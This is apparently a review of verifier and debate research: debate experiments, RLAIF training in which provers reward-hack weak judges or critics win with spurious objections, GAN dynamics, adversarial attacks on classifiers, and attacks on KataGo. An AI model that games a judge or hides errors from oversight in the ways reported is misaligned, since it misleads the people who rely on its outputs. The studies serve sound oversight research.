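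This criticism doesn't undermine the measurements on people, because the judges did have the passage and still accepted more wrong answers. The claim that ordinary RLHF produces such answers by default has much weaker support. The question-answering experiment is better evidence of what approval training does when the prover cannot answer correctly, which can also happen when a task is too hard.

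### An opponent who can answer back

Wen's experiments had no one arguing the other side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an opponent makes a difference. It also used QuALITY questions, but hid the story from the judge and showed it only to the models that were arguing. In the debate condition, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the consultancy condition, one model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. A program marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the judges were told to trust only those.

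| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%. The human results come from 21 judges and 953 judgements. People who asked questions during the debate did no better than people who only read the finished debate.

The team then made the arguing models more persuasive, a term it uses whether the judge is a model or a human. It used best-of-n selection, in which a model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument and a second model without access to the story picked the version most likely to win over a judge. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive single advisers. Advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, perhaps because their earlier training had already made them good at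 defending right ones.

The difference follows partly from how the two conditions work. If a single adviser became so persuasive that the judge always agreed, the judge would be right exactly half the time, because the adviser's answer is wrong half the time. Two debaters cannot both win, so persuasiveness that they share cancels out. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale, the system that ranks chess players. If g is the rating of the debater arguing for the correct answer minus that of its opponent, the judge's accuracy is

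accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)).

When g is zero, the judge is right half the time, and when g is 200 points, 76% of the time. Adding 300 points to both debaters' ratings doesn't change the judge's accuracy. More persuasive debaters therefore make the judge more accurate only if the debater with the true answer gains more than the one with the false answer. In these experiments, g did grow as debaters became more persuasive overall, but the rules of debate don't guarantee this.

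The verified quotations probably explain much of the advantage. A debater can find a passage that contradicts a false answer, and the judge can trust that the passage exists. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the usual cause was a weak argument from the correct side, often a poor choice of quotation.

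### Arguments that an opponent cannot refute

An opponent's usefulness also depends on whether it can find the flaw and explain it briefly. Suppose a debater presents a 200-step argument with one false step, and the opponent can examine only ten steps. If it picks them at random, it finds the false one 5% of the time. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong and still have nothing specific to show the judge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Khan's debates could not test it because each transcript was limited to 900 words. Theorists have proposed a variant, prover–estimator debate, to reduce the risk, but the experiments described here did not test that variant.

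In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see the whole problem, as a verifier of mathematics or code normally can. A strong model proposed a program or the solution to a visual puzzle, a copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings of models, the judge's false-positive rate was 7.3 to 10.0 points lower with the critic than with the proposer alone, while its false-negative rate stayed roughly flat. The other two pairings showed no gain. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the work much less often after hearing the critic. It tended to summarise the critic's objection as evidence instead of testing it.

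Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the effect came from a single independent critique. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis.

### Training the opponent as well

Khan's team only selected arguments, so its result does not show what would happen under reinforcement learning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. (RLAIF is RLHF with feedback from a model instead of people.) In the baseline, the prover wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The prover's reward r was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote an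 objection before the vote and earned 1 − r. The team used the answer key only to measure the outcome.

Without a critic, the prover's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts stopped correlating with the truth. Adding a critic preserved that correlation for much longer and kept accuracy near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%), and training on the answer key reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop training there.

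The first attempts at this training failed in a different way. With no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts and so rejected even correct solutions. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced but stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton's team thinks that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a parallel study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised accuracy on easier mathematics problems while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

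Debate has helped people too, but less than Khan's 88% would suggest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debaters had no source text or quotation checker, which may account for the lower figure. The team also suggests that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the statistical test for that gave p = 1.0, which doesn't support the claim.

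Model judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. When panels of identical models discussed their verdicts, a minority with the correct answer abandoned it more often than a minority with a wrong answer switched to the correct one. Panels of different models showed the reverse. So the truth does not always have the advantage it had in Khan's debates.

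### Persuasiveness as a training target

The best argument for training on persuasiveness is that it needs no answer key. For a summary of a long document or an open-ended research question, a judge's approval may be the only signal available. Khan's selection and Kenton's training both improved accuracy using approval alone, and Kenton's improvement persisted over many steps of reinforcement learning. If an opponent can point to checkable evidence and the judge checks it, a persuasive argument is more likely to be correct.

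The conditions that favour debate do not hold if the critic is no better than the judge, if the judge repeats claims instead of checking them, or if the flaw lies in an argument too long to break down and check. Long objections persuaded Kenton's judge, and graders can also favour a style. Rewarding only convincingness, with no opponent, provides none of debate's protections. None of these studies tested human judges against debaters trained to win by reinforcement learning. Wen's judges faced a trained prover with no opponent, Khan's and Carro's read debates between models that had not been trained for debate, and Kenton's judge was a model.

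Measures of approval other than the training reward may not reveal the problem either. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a model that received top ratings from evaluators on more than 80% of its answers after RLHF, a 48% increase. On a test set about marketplace advice, the same training increased the model's use of unverified claims, empty rhetoric and technically true but misleading statements. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that provers trained on a reasoning judge's verdicts learned adversarial answers that also scored well with a stronger judge and on a widely used public benchmark.

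## Generators and discriminators: the precedent of generative adversarial networks

The judges in the debate experiments stayed fixed while the provers changed. A developer can also retrain the verifier as the prover improves, which makes training a game in which both players learn. Researchers have worked with such games longest in the form of generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks trained against each other so that one learns to imitate a set of data, such as photographs of faces.

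### The game and its equilibrium

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks. The generator G turns random numbers z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data rather than the generator. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator corresponds to a prover and the discriminator to a learned verifier.

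Both players act on a single quantity:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real samples x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z.

The value function V is high when the discriminator D gives real samples high scores and fake samples low ones. Training adjusts D to raise V and the generator G to lower it, so the game is a minimax problem.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator follows from a short calculation. Suppose a given image x has probability density p_data among the real data and p_g among the generator's samples. If the discriminator gives it the score y, the image contributes p_data log y + p_g log(1 − y) to V. The slope of this expression is p_data/y − p_g/(1 − y), which is zero at

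y = p_data / (p_data + p_g).

The best discriminator gives a score of 0.75 to an image three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output. That score falls if the generator starts producing the image more often. Once the generator matches the data exactly, the best score is 0.5 for every image, and the discriminator can only guess. V then equals −log 4, about −1.39. Against any other generator, the best discriminator achieves a higher V, so matching the data exactly is the generator's only optimum.

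Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this point, but their proof assumes that the discriminator becomes optimal at every step and that the generator's distribution can change directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states the same assumptions. Real GANs adjust the parameters of two neural networks, usually with one or a few discriminator steps for each generator step. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold for such networks.

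Under the original objective in the 2014 paper, the generator learns almost nothing early in training, when its fakes are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them. If the discriminator gives a fake a score of 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw output is only 0.01 in size. Goodfellow's team therefore trained the generator to raise log D, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point. A prover has a similar problem when the verifier rejects every solution in a group, since every advantage is then zero.

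### Why the players go in circles

A game with two numbers shows how training can fail even when an equilibrium exists. One player chooses θ to make the product θψ as small as possible, and the other chooses ψ to make it as large as possible. At (0, 0), neither can gain by moving alone. Suppose both move at the same time, each taking a step of size 0.1 in the direction that helps it most:

new θ = θ − 0.1ψ,  new ψ = ψ + 0.1θ.

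Starting from (1, 0), the pair moves to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). When we square the two new values and add them, the cross terms cancel and leave 1.01(θ² + ψ²). The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, about half a percent, at every step:

| Step | θ | ψ | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
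| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.17 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.37 |

After 63 steps, the players have gone once around the equilibrium and their distance from it has grown by 37%. With steps of 0.01, the distance grows by only about 3% per lap, but it never shrinks.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in a small GAN. All the real data sit at the point 0, the generator puts all its samples at θ, and the discriminator scores a point x as ψx, with higher scores for likely fakes. In one version of the GAN objective, the players compete over exactly the product θψ. When both players update at once, their distance from the equilibrium grows at every step, at any step size, and this also holds for the original GAN objective. When they take turns, they circle the equilibrium without approaching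 it.

The table shows why. At step 16 the generator has almost reached the right answer, θ = 0, but the discriminator's slope ψ is near its largest. That slope pushes the generator past the real data, the slope then has to reverse, and the cycle repeats. Nothing in the game rewards the discriminator for reducing its slope to zero when the generator is right.

This failure depends on the data. Mescheder's team points out that training converges near the equilibrium when the real and generated samples spread smoothly through the whole space of possible samples. Natural images may occupy only a thin slice of that space, and in that case the discriminator can keep a steep slope in directions in which the real data don't vary.

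### Old fakes pass again

The discriminator in the two-number game has a single parameter, so it cannot learn about one region without changing its output on another. A large network could in principle remember every earlier fake, but *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) showed that it often does not. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new.

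Their simplest test used real data in eight clusters arranged in a circle. The discriminator at step 3,500 accepted fakes that the generator had produced at step 3,000. Each update uses only the current fakes and the real data, so nothing keeps the old fakes' scores low. As the discriminator pushed the generator away from one region, it raised the scores of regions the generator had already visited, and the fakes rotated around the circle indefinitely.

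Thanh-Tung and Tran also tracked the scores of a fixed set of fake images of handwritten digits from step 10,000 to step 200,000. The ordinary discriminator's scores for the same fake seemed to vary randomly over time. If a verifier behaved the same way, an exploit caught in one round of hardening could work again a few rounds later, without any new discovery by the prover.

Forgetting worsens another failure, mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample, or only one, however varied the real data are. Goodfellow's team warned of it in 2014 and called it "the Helvetica scenario". Against a fixed discriminator, a generator does best by putting all its samples where the score is highest. The discriminator then learns to reject that kind of sample, and the generator moves to another. According to *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*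 (2018), the generator can return to the old kinds once further updates have overwritten what the discriminator had learned about them.

Provers can concentrate in a similar way, as Egashira's did on the word "python". Retraining a verifier on such a prover's output would give it thousands of copies of one mistake and very few examples of any other.

### Storing old samples and flattening the discriminator

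One remedy is to keep earlier fakes in the discriminator's training data. In the small GAN with all its real data at 0, a discriminator that sees one fake on the right learns to give lower scores to points further right, so any point on the left scores better than the real data. Thanh-Tung and Tran replaced the one-parameter discriminator with a small network and added one old fake on the left. The discriminator then had to score the real data best, and the generator settled near 0.

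This fix is less practical for images because the number of stored samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, and images have many dimensions. Kirchner and colleagues nevertheless apply the idea to verifier training by mixing solutions from earlier rounds into each new round.

Another remedy is a gradient penalty, which charges the discriminator for having a steep slope. Two common versions add

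(γ/2) × average squared slope of D

to the discriminator's loss. R1 takes the average over real samples and R2 over fakes, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the θψ game, both amount to a cost of (γ/2)ψ², so the discriminator's update becomes

new ψ = ψ + 0.1(θ − γψ).

With γ = 1 and the same start, the distance from the equilibrium after 63 steps is about 0.04, compared with 1.37 without the penalty. Mescheder and colleagues proved that R1 and R2 also make larger GANs converge if training starts close enough to the equilibrium.

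Penalties also reduce forgetting. R1 makes the real data a local peak in the discriminator's score, so what distinguishes real data from one batch of fakes also helps against the next. When Thanh-Tung and Tran used a related penalty on the lines between real and fake samples, the discriminator consistently scored old fakes below 0.5. On one set of photographs, they had more success by weighting real samples ten times as heavily as fakes in the discriminator's loss. This raised the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, from 2.05 to 3.38, compared with 2.71 for the penalty alone. The equivalent for a verifier would be penalizing it more heavily for rejecting correct solutions.

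The proofs of convergence say little about the start of training, when the generator is far from the data. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*, tested several combinations on images made by stacking handwritten digits, which fall into 1,000 equally common kinds:

| Loss and penalties | Kinds of image produced, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
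| Original loss, R1 only | Training diverged |
| Paired loss, R1 only | Training diverged |
| Original loss, R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Paired loss, R1 and R2 | 1,000 |

The paired loss scores each fake relative to a real sample. With the original loss, the discriminator can sometimes separate real from fake with a single boundary, and the generator only has to move its fakes just across it. Comparing fakes with individual real samples puts a boundary near each real sample, which makes it harder for the generator to leave out some kinds of real data.

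R1 alone satisfied the local convergence theorem but still failed at any strength between 0.1 and 100. The team's explanation is that a penalty on real samples does little to restrain a powerful discriminator's behaviour on fakes early in training. With both penalties and a modernised network, their model scored 2.75 on 256-pixel faces using the standard error measure (FID, where lower is better), against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN. *GAS* (2025) uses the same loss to speed up another kind of image generator. GAN training is much more dependable than it was, at least for images, but there is still no general guarantee. The 2026 survey describes the current remedies as "practical game-optimization methods, not exact saddle solvers", where a saddle is a point at which neither player can improve alone.

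### How far the comparison holds for provers and verifiers

A GAN labels each sample by its origin, so the discriminator trains on even a perfect generated photograph as a fake. A verifier instead trains on whether the solution is correct, regardless of who wrote it. Its ideal score for a given solution is therefore 1 or 0 and does not change with the prover, while the ideal discriminator's score for an image depends on the generator's distribution p_g. As a result, what the verifier learns from old exploits does not conflict with what it learns from new ones, though it may still forget old exploits once it stops training on them.

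The advantage shrinks when the verifier cannot tell solutions apart. Suppose that a group of solutions all look the same to it, because the deciding step is beyond its ability to check. The best score it can give them is the share of them that are correct:

score = c / (c + w),

where c and w are the amounts of correct and wrong solutions from that group in its training data. This is the GAN formula again. If a sneaky prover fills the group with as many wrong solutions as there are correct ones, the best score is 1/2, despite perfect labels. More rounds of the same game would not help such a verifier. It would need more ability, or correct solutions written in a way that it can check.

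In a GAN, the real data are fixed, and only the generator changes, since it is trained to close the gap between real and fake samples. In Kirchner's setup, the helpful prover can change too, because training can move its correct solutions towards forms that are easier to recognise as correct. The sneaky prover may imitate those forms, so whether the gap between correct and wrong solutions widens depends on how hard it is to make a wrong solution look like them.

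Text also changes how the attacker learns. Goodfellow's generator is differentiable, so training can use the discriminator's score to work out how to adjust each pixel. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts, so a prover usually has to write whole solutions and learn from their scores. It therefore cannot learn an exploit that it never writes, as with "python" and Egashira's instruction-trained Qwen. This makes a sneaky prover worse at searching than a GAN's generator, and a verifier that withstands it may still have blind spots that a different attacker would find. Gradient penalties are also harder to transfer to text because they need gradients with respect to the sample, which stored solutions do not.

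The largest difference between GANs and verifier training is which model the developer wants to keep. A GAN's developer wants the generator, and once it matches the data, the discriminator scores everything 1/2 and is no longer needed. In verifier training, the same outcome would be a complete loss of soundness, and the verifier's scores could no longer guide best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.

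### Training a reasoner and its discriminator together

In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the GAN approach to a language model that solves mathematics problems. Their main prover, which they call the reasoner, had 7 billion parameters, and their discriminator had 1.5 billion. They cut each solution into slices of roughly 320 tokens, and the discriminator judged each slice as sound or unsound. The reasoner's reward was the share of slices judged sound, plus 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer.

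The discriminator was first trained on verdicts from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. During joint training, it received two rewards. The GAN objective rewarded it for telling the reasoner's slices from reference slices. An alignment reward, with half the weight, rewarded it for verdicts that matched the correctness of the final answer, since sound slices should belong to solutions that end correctly.

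Neither reward measures soundness directly. The GAN reward penalises the discriminator for mistaking a sound slice by the reasoner for a reference slice. If a solution has nine sound slices and one with an error that makes the answer wrong, the discriminator gets the highest alignment reward by rejecting all ten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment reward is noisy and credit the GAN reward with stabilising it.

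They tested the result on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year, and report the percentage solved in one attempt:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter reasoner | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Answer key only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Answer key and a fixed, untuned critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Answer key and a fixed, tuned discriminator | 58.6 | 42.0 |
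| Answer key and a discriminator trained jointly | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Joint training scored 2.7 points higher than the fixed discriminator on the 2024 problems and 2.3 points higher on the 2025 problems, a gain of less than one problem in each set of 30. Each score is an average over three training runs, with ten sets of answers per run, so the gain is more credible than one from a single run. On the 2024 problems, the alignment reward alone scored 59.4 and the GAN reward alone scored 60.2.

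Liu and colleagues say that the discriminator learns to detect subtler errors as the reasoner improves, which is one possible reading of the table. They did not measure the discriminator's false positives or false negatives before and after training, or run a new attack against it. The reasoner might also gain from a jointly trained discriminator because the rewards are more varied, or because the discriminator pushes it towards the style of the reference solutions. The answer key supplied half of the maximum reward in these runs, which would have limited how much the reasoner could gain by fooling the discriminator. After training, only the reasoner is used, as with a GAN's generator.

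The team tried training without the answer key. They stopped each solution after three slices and rewarded the reasoner only with the discriminator's verdicts. The reasoner scored 57.7 on AIME 2024 after six hours, compared with 56.3 after sixteen hours of ordinary training on the key. So the discriminator's approval was a useful signal of correctness for at least that long. The reasoner might still have found exploits with more time, and three slices gave it less room to build a misleading argument than a full solution would.

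A final experiment came closer to a pure GAN. The team trained the discriminator to distinguish the reasoning style of Google's Gemini from that of DeepSeek's model, then trained the reasoner against it for 3,000 steps. Before this training, ten students who had studied both styles picked out the real Gemini text from a pair 82.3% of the time. Afterwards they did so 55.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The reasoner had learned to imitate Gemini's style, but the test did not measure whether its mathematics was correct.

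## Hardened image classifiers and Go programs against new attackers

Liu and colleagues did not test their discriminator against a new attack. Researchers have run such tests for longest on image classifiers, which label what a picture shows, and most strictly on programs that play the board game Go. Like an image classifier, a Go program contains a learned model, which evaluates board positions instead of pictures.

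### Small changes that flip a classifier's answer

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misjudge it. A person looking at an altered photograph of a cat still sees a cat, but the classifier labels it a truck. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the attacker may change each value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

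Such changes work because they add up. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the colour values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by

ε × (sum of the sizes of the weights).

With ε = 8/255 and weights of average size 0.01, the fall is about 0.96, although each colour value contributes only about 0.0003. Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but an attacker who has the network can still compute how its error changes with each colour value.

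Adversarial training makes this attack part of the training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, gave it its standard form:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its true class, θ the network's parameters, L the size of the network's error, and S the set of permitted changes δ. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst change to each image. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts θ to reduce the error on those worst images.

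Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random δ and repeats

δ ← clip(δ + a × sign(slope of L with respect to δ)),

where a is a small step size and "clip" brings any value outside the limit back to it. The program does this again for every batch of images, so the network always trains on attacks against its current parameters. In practice, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) got better results by mixing in unaltered images, which helps the network stay accurate on them.

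Madry's team argued that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that uses only gradients, which included all the attacks in use at the time. The argument applies only to changes within S, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make.

### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

Many other defences looked strong until somebody who knew how they worked attacked them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is final, by an attacker who knows how it works. It compares the last adaptive attack to a test on unseen data. If the developer changes the defence afterwards, somebody has to attack the new version.

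The paper also recommends counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. The classifier is 50% accurate against either attack alone, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists defences that failed. Carlini and Wagner got past ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks got past all seven, at least in part. Such a defence hides the gradients that an attacker follows, for example by rounding the colour values, but leaves the classifier's errors in place, so an attacker who estimates the gradients in another way can still find the errors. Likewise, a prover's failure against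 a verifier that scores every solution zero may be weak evidence of soundness.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). These cases are the most instructive because the developers had already tested their defences with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

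The leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench* (2020) therefore combines a standard test with attacks that outsiders design for particular defences. The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. These are some of the entries that RobustBench listed for CIFAR-10 in April 2026, under the limit of 8 steps per colour value:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under best known attack |
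|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Top-ranked model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse would rank first under AutoAttack alone. Four other published defences on the list kept less than 2% accuracy under attack, although each classified about 90% of unaltered images correctly.

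The best robust accuracy from adversarial training has risen by about 30 points since Madry's model. The top model, which was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, still loses 20 points of accuracy when an attacker may alter the images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked this 2024 model first. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy RobustBench lists is 42.66%.

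Some defences come with a proof that no permitted change can alter the answer. One such model on the CIFAR-10 list has a guarantee for 32.24% of the images, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Three levels of robustness

A hardened model may withstand the attacks it trained on, new attacks of the same kind, or new kinds of attack. For images, attacks are of the same kind if they stay within S, the set of permitted changes. AutoAttack tests models against new attacks within S, so the top model's 73.71% measures robustness to new attacks of the same kind.

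A different limit shows why this may not carry over to new kinds of attack. If the attacker must instead keep the overall size of the change, √(sum of the squared changes), below 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, it can move a single colour value by 127 steps, about 16 times what the 8-step limit permits. A change of 8 steps in all 3,072 values has an overall size of 1.74, which breaks the new limit, so each limit allows changes that the other forbids.

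*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, found that PGD training protects mainly against the types of attack used in training. RobustBench ranks models on a separate list for each way of limiting the change to an image, so a high rank on one list does not establish robustness on another. *Auto-ART* (2026), a preprint, reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points between different limits across ten models. If that gap is subtracted from the leaderboard score, a model with 66% robust accuracy would keep about 42%. The figure comes from one study and is only a rough indication.

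### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began, uses a neural network with two main outputs. The policy head proposes moves. The value head estimates the probability of winning from the current position, so it serves as a learned verifier. KataGo trains by playing against itself. The value head learns to predict the winners of those games, and the policy head learns to imitate the moves that KataGo chose after searching ahead. The search relies on the value head's estimates of future positions, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

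Self-play gives KataGo's value head little experience of positions that KataGo would never play into. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to find such positions. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used its own network for its moves and KataGo's network for the replies. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters. An attacker that always loses learns little, so the team started it against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

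The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, a region counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. KataGo passed while a few hopeless enemy stones were still in its territory, the attacker passed too, and KataGo lost. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and it was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

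Wang's team then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still lose it the game. The old attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. A new attacker learned a different strategy, the cyclic attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker forms a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo fails to rescue the ring despite many chances, and the attacker captures it.

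The cyclic attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. Viewed as a verifier, the value head had accepted a losing position as a win.

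The attacker lost to amateurs whom KataGo beat. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

KataGo's developer suggested in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that the network may have learned a simple local rule in which neighbouring stones pass along a count of the empty points next to their group. That rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. On a ring, counts passed between neighbours can return to where they started, which might be why the rule fails there.

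### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove this weakness, each with newly trained attackers.

KataGo's developer had already started the first defense in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made cyclic positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original cyclic attacker stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against a hardened version from May 2023, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng's team attacked versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on such positions for more than twice as long as the May 2023 version.

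For their second defence, the team ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained that attacker further against the hardened KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the local rule came from the convolutional design, the transformer might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer entirely on games it played against itself and estimated that it reached top human level at 32,768 visits.

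All three programs did well against old attackers. The original cyclic attacker won no games against the programs trained on hand-made positions and 2.5% against the transformer at 512 visits. After the nine rounds, the earlier attackers won only a low single-digit percentage against the final program. Newly trained attackers did much better:

| Hardened program | New attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
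|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained further from the rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
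| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained further from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Training the transformer's attacker took more compute than training the transformer, because the team trained the transformer only briefly. Most of the attacker's compute went into the original attacker, and adapting it took less compute than training the transformer.

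Hardening made the program harder to attack. The separately trained attacker beat the nine-round program at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096, where the original attacker had beaten unhardened KataGo 97% of the time. Hardening also weakened ordinary play, since unhardened KataGo won 66% of its games against the nine-round program at equal search.

### What the surviving attacks had in common

All but one of the new attackers in the table used a version of the cyclic attack. The rings ranged from long, large ones to ones enclosing only a minimal group, and they differed in position and in the shape of the stones inside. These differences are minor to a human player, because the defence is always to capture the inner group before the attacker captures the ring, which amateurs can do virtually every time. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had trained on, but that skill did not carry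 over reliably to the others.

The nine-round program failed against new attackers because it had not learned a general rule for rings, not because it had forgotten old attacks. Unlike the discriminators that Thanh-Tung and Tran studied, it kept data from every earlier round in its training set, and it went on beating the old attackers. The separately trained attacker is good evidence of the missing rule, because the team started it from an early network that did not yet use the cyclic attack, and it still developed one.

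The gift attack was the exception. It led KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented the recapture. A human would not offer the stones. KataGo had trained on cyclic positions, so this was a new kind of attack. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, above the 64 that Tseng's team gives as the threshold for superhuman play, but it weakened when KataGo searched more.

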